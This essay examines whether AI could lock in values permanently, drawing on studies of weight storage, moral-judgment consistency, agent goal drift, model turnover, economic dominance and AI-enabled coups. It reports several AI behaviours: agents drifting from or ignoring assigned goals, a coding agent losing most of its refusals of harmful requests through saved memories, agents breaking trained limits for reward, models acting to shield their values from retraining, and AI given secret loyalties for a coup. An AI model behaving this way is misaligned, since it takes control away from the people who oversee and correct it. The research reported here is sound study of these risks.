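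Under a world government, there would be no immigration from other countries, but people could still move between regions. If everyone already held the same values, this movement would not change any region's values, as in Mesoudi's model after 30 steps. If the regions still differed, migrants could change the balance of opinion within each of them, though they might have no influence over the AI systems that governed the whole world.

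If no single power took over, AI could increase or reduce migration. Rich countries admit many migrants because they need workers, and they would have less reason to do so if AI did most of the work. AI could also make borders easier to police. But if AI made some countries far richer than others, more people would want to move to them. And if people no longer needed jobs, they might choose where to live by how much they liked the society, which would make migration a better test of a society's values.

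A regime that wanted to keep its values forever would also have to decide whether to let people leave. If it refused, its critics would remain at home. If it let them settle around another star, the remaining population might be more loyal, but the settlers could preserve their own values for centuries and eventually return as rivals.

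## Whether AI systems keep and copy values exactly

A regime that wanted to stay the same for centuries would need AI systems whose values didn't change, and so would settlers around another star who wanted to stay loyal to it. Anyone can copy software perfectly, but keeping the same goals while learning is much harder, and neither ensures that a new model will have the values of the old one.

### Storing the file

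A computer stores a model's weights as bits, which are ones and zeros. Now and then heat, radiation or a failing part flips one. Error correction uses extra bits stored with the data to find and repair such errors.

The simplest method is to keep several copies and take a majority vote. Suppose an institution stores three copies on separate machines, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. At every check, a program compares the copies bit by bit and changes any odd one out to match the other two. The vote fails only if at least two of the three copies of a bit have flipped. Each of the three possible pairs has a one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping together, so the vote fails about three times in a trillion.

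But a model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 16 trillion bits, so about 48 of them would still go wrong at every check. With seven copies of the model, a bit would go wrong only if at least four of its copies flipped. An institution that checked every month for a million years would then have less than a 1 per cent chance of ending up with even one wrong bit.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that more efficient codes need much less extra storage. An institution can also use voting for calculations by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result.

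These figures assume that errors occur independently in each copy, so the copies would have to be far apart. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, agrees that digital systems could preserve values perfectly this way for a very long time. This method is far more reliable than passing values from parent to child.

However, error correction only ensures that a computer does what its program and data specify. If a system learns from experience, learning is part of what the program specifies. If some experience makes the system less honest, error correction will preserve the new weights as exactly as it preserved the old ones.

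### One file, many answers

Even a model whose weights never change can give different moral verdicts on the same case. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When a model judged the same text three times, its verdicts differed in 4 to 13 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about what chance alone would produce. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3 per cent.

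Other models have been steadier. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude models gave the same answers 97.5 to 98.8 per cent of the time when asked identical moral questions two to four weeks apart. A GPT model gave the same answers 85.6 per cent of the time over a few days. The form of the answer also matters, since *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short answers and in long ones.

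None of this is goal drift. A loaded die gives different numbers on different throws, but it is loaded the same way each time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, after putting 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. Answers fluctuated around a stable centre, and for 11 of 21 representative models they varied less than people's answers in any of the comparison countries.

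But the variation is a problem for MacAskill's plan to store an AGI and consult it centuries later, because someone would have to describe each new case to it. If the AGI were as sensitive to how a case is described as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models, whoever wrote the descriptions could change about a quarter of its verdicts without altering the AGI itself. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest asking several copies and varying the description, which would at least show which verdicts depended on the wording.

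### Why learning might change an AI's goals

Finnveden and colleagues give two main reasons why an AI's goals might change as it learns.

An AGI's values may be spread through the rest of its mind. Human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, many of which also help people understand the world. If an AGI's mind works like this, learning about the world could shift its values by accident. Error correction could fully protect its goals only if they sat in a separate part of its mind, and Hanson doubts that they would.

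The meaning of an AI's concepts may also shift. Surgeons, for example, have long had a rule against taking a heart from a living donor. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that doctors should count people as dead if their brains had permanently stopped working, even if a ventilator kept their hearts beating. The rule stayed the same, but it now allowed operations it would once have forbidden. An AI that learned a great deal might reinterpret its goals in the same way, and it could be unclear whether it had abandoned them or understood them better.

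Values may still drift less often in AI systems than in people, whose goals change with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because such changes helped their ancestors survive.

Finnveden and colleagues propose limiting any drift that remains by resetting AI systems to an earlier, well-tested version as often as possible. Where a job requires long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the system doing it. Many systems with slightly different backgrounds could also judge important questions separately and go with the majority.

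Majority judgement works very well against random mistakes. If each of nine copies has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about once in 1,100 cases. But copies with the same weights will tend to make the same mistakes. If a new idea misleads all nine, they will all vote for the wrong judgement. An institution could use differently built models to make the mistakes more independent, but those models might not have had exactly the same values to begin with.

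### Agents under pressure

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift in AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, set a goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then received emails and news articles promoting the other goal, though none directly ordered them to switch.

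Arike and colleagues scored drift from 0, for an agent that invested as faithfully as it had without pressure, to 1, for complete drift. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling an agent that its assigned goal was its only goal reduced drift significantly, and the best agent stayed almost perfectly faithful through more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

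Newer models drifted much less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a similar simulation ten times with each model, for 30 trading quarters per run. All the models except GPT-4o-mini, an older one, showed practically no drift.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted from its assigned goal, and showed them its record. Several kept investing as GPT-4o-mini had, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered from a similar handover in a simulated emergency room where agents ranked patients, so the risk of inheriting drift depends on the task.

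The models may mostly have been continuing whatever pattern they saw. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the system prompt halfway through, so that an agent first told to maximise profit was now told to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck to the old goal. A regime might want its officials to keep to their original instructions in this way, but not if it had just corrected a mistake in them.

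An agent that abandons its instructions may be sticking to values it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and an instruction that favoured one value over another. The code contained comments in favour of the other value. When the instruction favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini ignored the instruction more often as the tasks went on, and did so in every run by the ninth task. When the instruction favoured security, there was little drift towards speed. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, since it sometimes gave up privacy under pressure.

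This result supports the lock-in argument more than it seems to. Would-be rulers would want to train their values into the weights, and the experiment suggests that trained values can persist despite conflicting instructions. It also suggests that writing a constitution into a system prompt would be a poor way to enforce it.

Some agents also start out with the wrong values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played members of a simulated society with assigned values. By the stricter of two measures, those values drifted in only 1.9 per cent of the characters that GPT-4o played and 3.9 per cent of those that Gemini 2.5 Flash played. Yet only 10.3 per cent of characters were assigned traditional values and a strong concern for survival, while 37.2 per cent of Gemini's characters ended up with them. Since so few characters drifted during the conversations, most of the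 difference must have been there from the start.

### Whether a reset undoes what an agent has learned

In those experiments nobody retrained the models, and the agents kept no lasting memories. Agents that improve themselves can change in more ways.

The mildest way AI systems can modify themselves is to rewrite their own instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models do this repeatedly in 54 runs, starting from an empty system prompt. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model. Still, in 22 runs the model dropped at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version of its prompt had mentioned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut its prompt from 269 words to eight.

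A model that drops a word from its prompt hasn't necessarily dropped the value that word names. GPT-4o rewrote its prompt about a hundred times in one run, but in 20 comparisons of answers from before and after a rewrite, a blind judge couldn't reliably tell which was better. Every rewrite came from the same trained weights, which is probably why the core values kept coming back.

Memory can do more damage. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and save the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 per cent afterwards, when it could use those strategies. Its weights hadn't changed, so a check of the stored weights would have found nothing wrong.

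Shao and colleagues also tested models that had updated their own weights by training on tasks they had made up themselves. Safety scores fell in all of them. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) likewise found that agents abandoned the limits they had learned in training when breaking them brought rewards, and that this behaviour could spread between agents.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested a partial reset of an AI agent. The agent's original self-description said it was careful and aware of uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a quick, decisive agent and let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Its score on a measure of decisiveness rose from 2 to 7. When Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place, the score fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained. The test used a single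 small model and five tasks, so the exact fraction means little.

Deleting the memories as well would have returned the agent to exactly where it started, because nothing else had changed. So a complete reset works, but it also removes everything the agent has learned. Finnveden and colleagues accept that constantly resetting every system would make it impossible to act competently.

How much an AI system loses by starting afresh depends on its job. A system that reads X-rays could start afresh every morning and lose almost nothing. A system that conducts foreign policy needs to remember which promises other governments have broken, and those memories might also make it more suspicious or more ruthless. An institution could test each memory before giving it to a fresh copy, but a useful fact can also be a reason for the copy to behave differently.

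The problem also grows with time, because a restarted AGI has to learn what has changed since its makers stored it. After 300 years, that would include technologies, countries and perhaps kinds of mind that didn't exist before. The more the AGI had to learn before it could judge a case, the less the reset would protect it from drift. Formation Research even suggests regular restarts as a way to end a lock-in, because a restarted ruler would be out of date. Resets would therefore work much better for a regime that had halted most change than for one that still had rivals.

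### What a new model inherits

Developers can't give a larger model the values of a smaller one by copying the weights, because the two have different numbers of weights and often different designs. Instead, they usually train the new model on vast amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour in a second stage called post-training, much as a teacher would, with examples and ratings of its answers.

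In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) trained models on the same data about which answers to prefer, but with different algorithms, and they ended up with different values. A developer who kept the old data and changed the algorithm could therefore change a model's values without meaning to.

Traits can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers. Another model was trained on those numbers, which never mentioned cats, and sometimes came to love cats too. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights. If so, the effect may be rare in other kinds of training. But developers often train models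 on text that other models have written, and they can't rule out hidden traits just by reading it.

The models people use have changed noticeably from one release to the next. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how evenly models treated matching requests from opposite political sides. GPT-5 averaged 64.7 per cent, GPT-5.1 52.1, GPT-5.2 43.0 and GPT-5.5 57.2. The scores fell and then partly recovered, which looks more like a side effect of other decisions than deliberate improvement.

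Some companies' models have changed more than others'. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared 40 personality traits across several versions of each company's models. The average gap between the two most different versions was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini.

A model can change while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' answers daily. Claude Opus 5's answers were markedly more neutral than usual on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor, Opus 5.5.

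### Rewriting the instructions

Companies also revise the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation of the others. OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed advice on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

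Anthropic published a list of principles for its Claude models in 2023, some of them based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for its values, and said it expected to revise the constitution too.

Both companies have therefore moved from specific rules towards general values that a model has to interpret. This makes the documents more useful in situations nobody foresaw, but it also makes the values harder to preserve exactly. It is much easier to check whether a model still follows a rule about formatting than to tell whether two models mean the same thing by "care".

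A new document also has no effect on a model until the company trains the model on it or puts it in the prompt, and training may not produce what the document describes. So revising the document may not change the models' values much, and the company can also change those values without a revision.

### Turnover in a day

Replacing one AI model with another resembles generational turnover, but it can change views much faster. Suppose a company's old model supports some view in 40 per cent of its answers and the new one does so in 55 per cent. If the company moves all its users to the new model on the same day, support for the view in the answers they get rises by 15 points at once. In a human population where 2 per cent of people are replaced each year, the same gap between old and young would raise average support by 0.3 points a year.

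Training an AI system can also pass on values more erratically than raising children does. Millions of parents each make small mistakes, many of which cancel out, but when a company makes a mistake in training a model, every copy has it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered people excessively, and withdrew the update within days.

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. Saved weights make it possible to run an old model again, while no human society can bring back its previous generation. Old models' values could survive unchanged in storage without influencing anyone.

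Human generations also differ from AI models in that no single person or group chooses their values. A model's developer chooses its training data, its written principles and the tests it must pass before release, so replacing one model with the next is much closer to MacAskill's designed children than to ordinary generational turnover. Outsiders have some influence. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro released between March and June 2025. On some of the most extreme topics, such as committing violence, the last version tried to persuade people about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. The researchers partly credit their own work for this drop.

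But outsiders often can't tell what a company meant to do. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok 3 adjusted its answers to suit both liberal and conservative users, while the later Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Only xAI knows whether it intended this change. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the comparison unless they saved its answers.

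Developers' control is also incomplete. They increasingly use existing models to write and grade the material that trains new ones, which gives each generation some influence over the next. In some experiments, models have behaved in ways that would protect their values from retraining.

When a company publishes a model's weights, it gives up all control over what replaces that model. Anyone with the right computers can keep running the old version or train it to have different values.

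### How far present models are a guide

Changes in models' values between releases are weak evidence against lock-in, because AI companies aren't trying to keep those values fixed. They replace models to make them more capable, and often to change their behaviour. A regime that cared above all about stability could keep using the same model, especially if it had no rivals to keep up with.

The same changes do count against the idea that software has stable values by default. Nobody has yet shown that a much more capable model can have exactly the same values as its predecessor, or how to check whether it does. A regime that wanted both progress and permanent values would need a method that today's developers don't have.

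Current models also store their values in the same weights as everything else they have learned, the arrangement that most worries Finnveden and colleagues. A future AGI might be designed differently. The fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues found shows what can happen when an agent learns with few safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent whose makers test every memory.

Good results are just as hard to extrapolate to longer periods. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, the newer models showed no drift over ten runs of 30 quarters, or 300 quarters in total. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of drifting each quarter would have about a 74 per cent chance of passing that test, but about a 2 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years without drifting.

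Once AGI existed, the simulated tests that Finnveden and colleagues propose could run for centuries of simulated time, but they could include only inventions and arguments that a human or an AI had already thought of.

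## Whether AI would concentrate influence enough to end rivalry

Even if ten powers each put a perfectly faithful AI in charge of their affairs, the world's values might still keep changing. Each power's values would stay the same, but the powers that grew faster or fought better would displace the others, much as the imaginary island's average moved when the harbour village grew and the inland one shrank. Exact copying would ensure that the winner's values were one of the original ten sets, but it wouldn't determine which one.

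So values would stop changing worldwide only if the rivalry also ended. That could happen if one power became too strong for the others to resist, or if defence became so much easier than attack that every power could keep what it had.

### How a small lead could grow

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others. Each improvement in AI would speed up the next, so even a small lead could soon become decisive. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson works out an economic version in which the leader never has to attack anyone.

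Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. If two countries both grow at 3 per cent a year, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Larger economies would then grow faster. In his simplified model, the growth rate is current output times a constant k, so output after t years is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output.

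Suppose two countries neither trade with nor copy each other, and have outputs of 60 and 40. If k is 0.001, they start by growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year. The larger country's share of their combined output rises from 60 to 69 per cent after ten years and 93 per cent after 16. The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so no real economy could follow it for long, but the leader might pull far ahead before its growth slowed. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

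Trade makes it harder for one country to dominate. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded freely with one another, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

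A leader could also take resources that nobody owns yet, such as the energy of the Sun, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country far ahead in technology might produce 90 per cent of the world's output for a while, then lose its lead once there was little left to invent and the others caught up. But if it had claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy in the meantime, it could stay dominant even after everyone had the same technology.

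Dominance alone wouldn't make the ruling power's values permanent. MacAskill accepts that even a global dictator might give up power or reconsider. But he thinks serious reflection is less likely, because nobody could make a dictator listen to an opposing argument.

### Why the lead might leak away

Davidson considers imitation the most serious objection to his argument. The leading country has to discover new technology, while the others can copy it, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. Anyone who can buy access to a model can train another model on its output, and anyone who can buy a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

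Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to help the imitators. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI might tell German workers how to build better robots with German machines, and Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would do so.

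It is unclear whether American policy would concentrate influence enough to end rivalry. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and says the administration aims for American dominance. It proposes to achieve this partly by exporting technology. Exports might make other countries dependent on American AI, but they would also give those countries more to copy.

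Fear of setting a precedent might also keep a bloc from forming. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a trading bloc that leaves the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who expected this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doesn't find this argument very convincing, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a single government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

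He deliberately leaves war out of his argument. A nuclear-armed country that expected to become powerless within a few years might threaten to use its weapons while the threat still worked. Such a threat seems at least as serious an obstacle as trade.

A single company would find it harder still. Davidson imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI, a trillion dollars' worth of machines and nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake it in nine months, the company would have to double its machines every month, which would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimated one doubling a year for the period just after AGI, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the company might have much more capable AI by then, which makes faster doubling more plausible, but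 the government would still have strong reasons to intervene.

All these objections depend on technology leaking at roughly today's rate. If AI systems did most of the research, far fewer people would know the important secrets, so a rival would have fewer people to hire or bribe. The leading country could also block exports much more easily if a small group controlled both its government and its companies.

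### Whose help a coup would need

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Commanders of several elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for this kind of cooperation. Anyone who wants to seize a state now needs soldiers to obey, officials to run the government and engineers to maintain the power supply, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems and robots did these jobs, the plotters would only need the machines to obey.

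A head of state might openly insist that military AI obey whoever holds the office, even when the orders are illegal. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that tests didn't detect. If those systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and years later the army might be using AI that had it without any general knowing. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself, and so have access to more skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design than the rest of the government combined.

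A coup captures one country and leaves its foreign rivals in place. It matters for the world's values mainly if that country leads in AI, because the new rulers could then make the unusually coordinated effort that economic dominance requires, which Davidson doubts a democracy would make. They could forbid profitable exports without persuading voters or shareholders. The arguments about coups and economic dominance therefore strengthen each other.

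### If nobody could conquer anybody

Rivalry could also end without a winner. Castles and trenches once gave defenders a large advantage, but attackers eventually overcame them. MacAskill suggests that a defensive advantage might become permanent if it lasted until there were no new weapons left to invent.

His main example is the settlement of space. If a star system is much easier to hold than to capture, whoever gets there first can keep it indefinitely. By his estimate, the Sun puts out enough energy in a few minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. So the race to claim stars might begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion.

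The final distribution of stars would then depend heavily on the rules for the first claims, even if owners later traded stars or gave them away. If stars went to whoever reached them first, the groups that were strongest at the time would stay strongest. An auction would favour whoever was richest.

A world in which defence always beats attack would preserve a variety of values. Suppose three powers hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the world's resources and divide the stars in the same proportions. If a lead tends to grow, the largest power could eventually hold nearly everything, and only its values would have any influence. If defence always wins, the smallest power keeps its 10 per cent and can live by its own values for as long as it likes, even if they would have done badly in open competition.

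Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of global value lock-in covers this case, since it requires only that powerful actors' values stay within a much smaller set than before. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, they also count it as a lock-in event if many independent groups send out settlers in different directions and worldwide coordination becomes permanently impossible, which would lock in disunity. If one group later did something that all the others found monstrous, the others could do little beyond arguing against it.

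But secure borders don't stop a society from changing. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in 1991 and was unlikely to be invaded, yet it fell apart that year. Even if nobody can conquer a society, its people can still revolt, be persuaded by new arguments or come to admire their neighbours. Easy defence makes each power's share permanent, but to make its values permanent, a power would also need something like MacAskill's self-enforcing constitution. Without one, a galaxy of secure, separate societies could keep changing for a very long time. The main difference from Earth would be that no society would have to change to survive.

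### How concentrated AI is now

As of late 2026, no developer was close to having the best AI to itself. In a May table of model scores from Epoch AI, a research group, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was about eight points. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, was nearly eight points behind the leader. These scores suggest that control over AI is split among four or five serious competitors. They are less reassuring about state power, because the top four companies are all American and one government could regulate them all.

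Competitors with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not far behind those with closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched each of the best open ones. As of 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Open weights limit anyone's control over AI, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. They also affect the balance of power between states, because the leading open models are Chinese. According to the German broadcaster DW, China was once as much as five years behind the United States in advanced AI and is now only a few months behind, despite American limits on chip exports.

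Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute found it about five months behind on short hacking tasks, though the model did worse in longer simulated attacks. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on published tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers can prepare for the published ones.

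The gap between open-weight and closed models shows no clear trend either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap in hacking narrowed from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven in mid-2026. But in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the newest closed models.

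If progress sped up, the same gap in months would also mean a larger gap in capability. A rival four months behind has 79 per cent of the leader's capability if that capability doubles every year, but only about 6 per cent if it doubles every month. The present gap is therefore strong evidence against Davidson's argument only if AI keeps improving at roughly its present speed.

Imitators' costs are low as well. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheaper models did not get as far. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) thought that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Cheap alternatives limit any one company's influence over users only if people switch.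 OpenAI alone has about a billion users, so influence over what people read and hear may be more concentrated than the ability to build a good model.

### Who has the chips

Computing power is harder to copy than a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI's share was between 10 and 15 per cent.

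The leading labs' share of the world's AI computing power could rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates this with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent between them and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world made chips. Even the present rate of growth may be hard to keep up, because spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

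Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. If a developer seemed about to dominate, the companies it rents from, some of which build rival models, might therefore refuse to renew its contract. This limits developers' control over AI but limits state power much less, since all five owners are American companies and the US government could order any of them to cut off a customer.

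### The models nobody outside can use

Most of these comparisons cover only public models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than any they have released. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and some want to keep future ones for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

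Raschka also notes that companies may have reached a given score privately before they released a model that did. If the best internal models are six months ahead of the best public ones, an open model that trails the public ones by three months is nine months behind the internal ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead the internal models are.

This is the strongest current evidence of concentrated control over AI, and part of that concentration comes from caution. A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself also stops competitors from training on its answers, one of the main ways Davidson expects technology to spread. The company could then use the model to build the next one while everyone else worked with older tools. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

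If companies withheld their strongest models from the public, direct influence on users would at first be less concentrated, because people would go on talking to weaker models from a larger number of companies. As long as at least two companies had the strongest models, neither would have a monopoly. A government could still obtain such a model by taking over the company that made it or by demanding exclusive access.

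### What growing concentration would look like

The number of developers within a few months of the leader is probably the best public sign of how concentrated control over AI is. If it fell from four or five to one, and stayed there through several rounds of new models, the argument from competition would be much weaker. The argument would also be much weaker if the makers of the best open-weight models stopped publishing them, or if the top two developers came to use more than half of the world's computing power. A longer delay between training a model and releasing it would weaken it too, especially if the developer used the model for its own research in the meantime.

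State power would show up in different figures. Davidson's threshold is half of world output, so a rise in the American share from 25 per cent towards 50 would alarm anyone who takes his model seriously. The United States and its allies together already exceed that threshold, so their export rules are more informative than their share of output. They now restrict exports of advanced chips. If they also cut other countries off from AI services and AI-designed machines, they would be making something close to the effort he describes. Within a country, the signs would be how many soldiers, police and officials AI replaces, and whether those AI systems would refuse an illegal order from the person in charge.

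The number of chatbot brands could be a misleading measure of influence over users, because many products can run on one company's model. Better measures would be the share of all AI answers that come from a single developer's models and how often people switch. These wouldn't show which company has the best AI, since that company might have no public users.

A permanent advantage for defence would be harder to detect in advance. Military planners have misjudged the balance between attack and defence before, as in 1914, when most of Europe's general staffs expected attack to win quickly. The clearest early sign might be legal, such as a treaty or national law that let whoever first reached a resource in space keep it forever.

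## Whether plasticity is worth keeping, and how it could be kept

If one power won permanently, or several divided the stars among themselves forever, how bad the outcome would be depends on the values they kept and whether those values would otherwise have improved.

### Mistakes that few people notice

MacAskill wants values to stay changeable because he thinks today's probably contain serious mistakes. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he points out that writers since Plato have described ideal societies that now look dystopian. People in every generation have been sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and later generations found their errors obvious.

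Slavery is a good test of this argument. In 1700 many respectable Quakers in Pennsylvania owned slaves, and in 1738 the Quakers there disowned Benjamin Lay, who had protested loudly against slavery. Twenty years later their yearly meeting began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it forbade all members to own them. If someone had locked in Pennsylvania's values in 1738, slavery would have become permanent with the approval of devout people. MacAskill adds, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), that abolitionists had to spend decades building up their own influence. So free speech may not be enough. To find its mistakes, a society must also let people with unpopular views gain some power.

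But slavery had almost disappeared from England by about 1200, and in the seventeenth century the English took it up again in their colonies. The openness to change that later allowed abolition also allowed this great evil to return.

Some writers doubt that values tend to improve. Gwern, in *Narrowing Circle*, finds it odd that anyone could predict moral progress, since people who knew which of their views were wrong would presumably have changed them already. In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, Hanson describes present cultural change as random or maladaptive, and gives low fertility as an example.

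If change is random, it harms any society that is right more often than not. Suppose a society is right about 70 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions and changes its mind about ten of them at random. On average, it gives up seven correct views and three mistaken ones, leaving it right about 66. To improve on average, it must be more than 7/3 times as likely to drop any given mistake as any given correct view. A society that was right about 90 questions would need to be more than nine times as likely.

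So plasticity is worth having only if something makes people more likely to drop their mistakes. MacAskill thinks reason and empathy do this, and the Quakers are some evidence for his view, since they changed their minds largely through argument. A society that can still change can also recover a good value it has lost, unlike one whose values are locked in.

### Protections that were meant to last

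Other people worry more about losing the decent values a society already has. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making some basic human rights permanent. They also think some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from ever being locked in.

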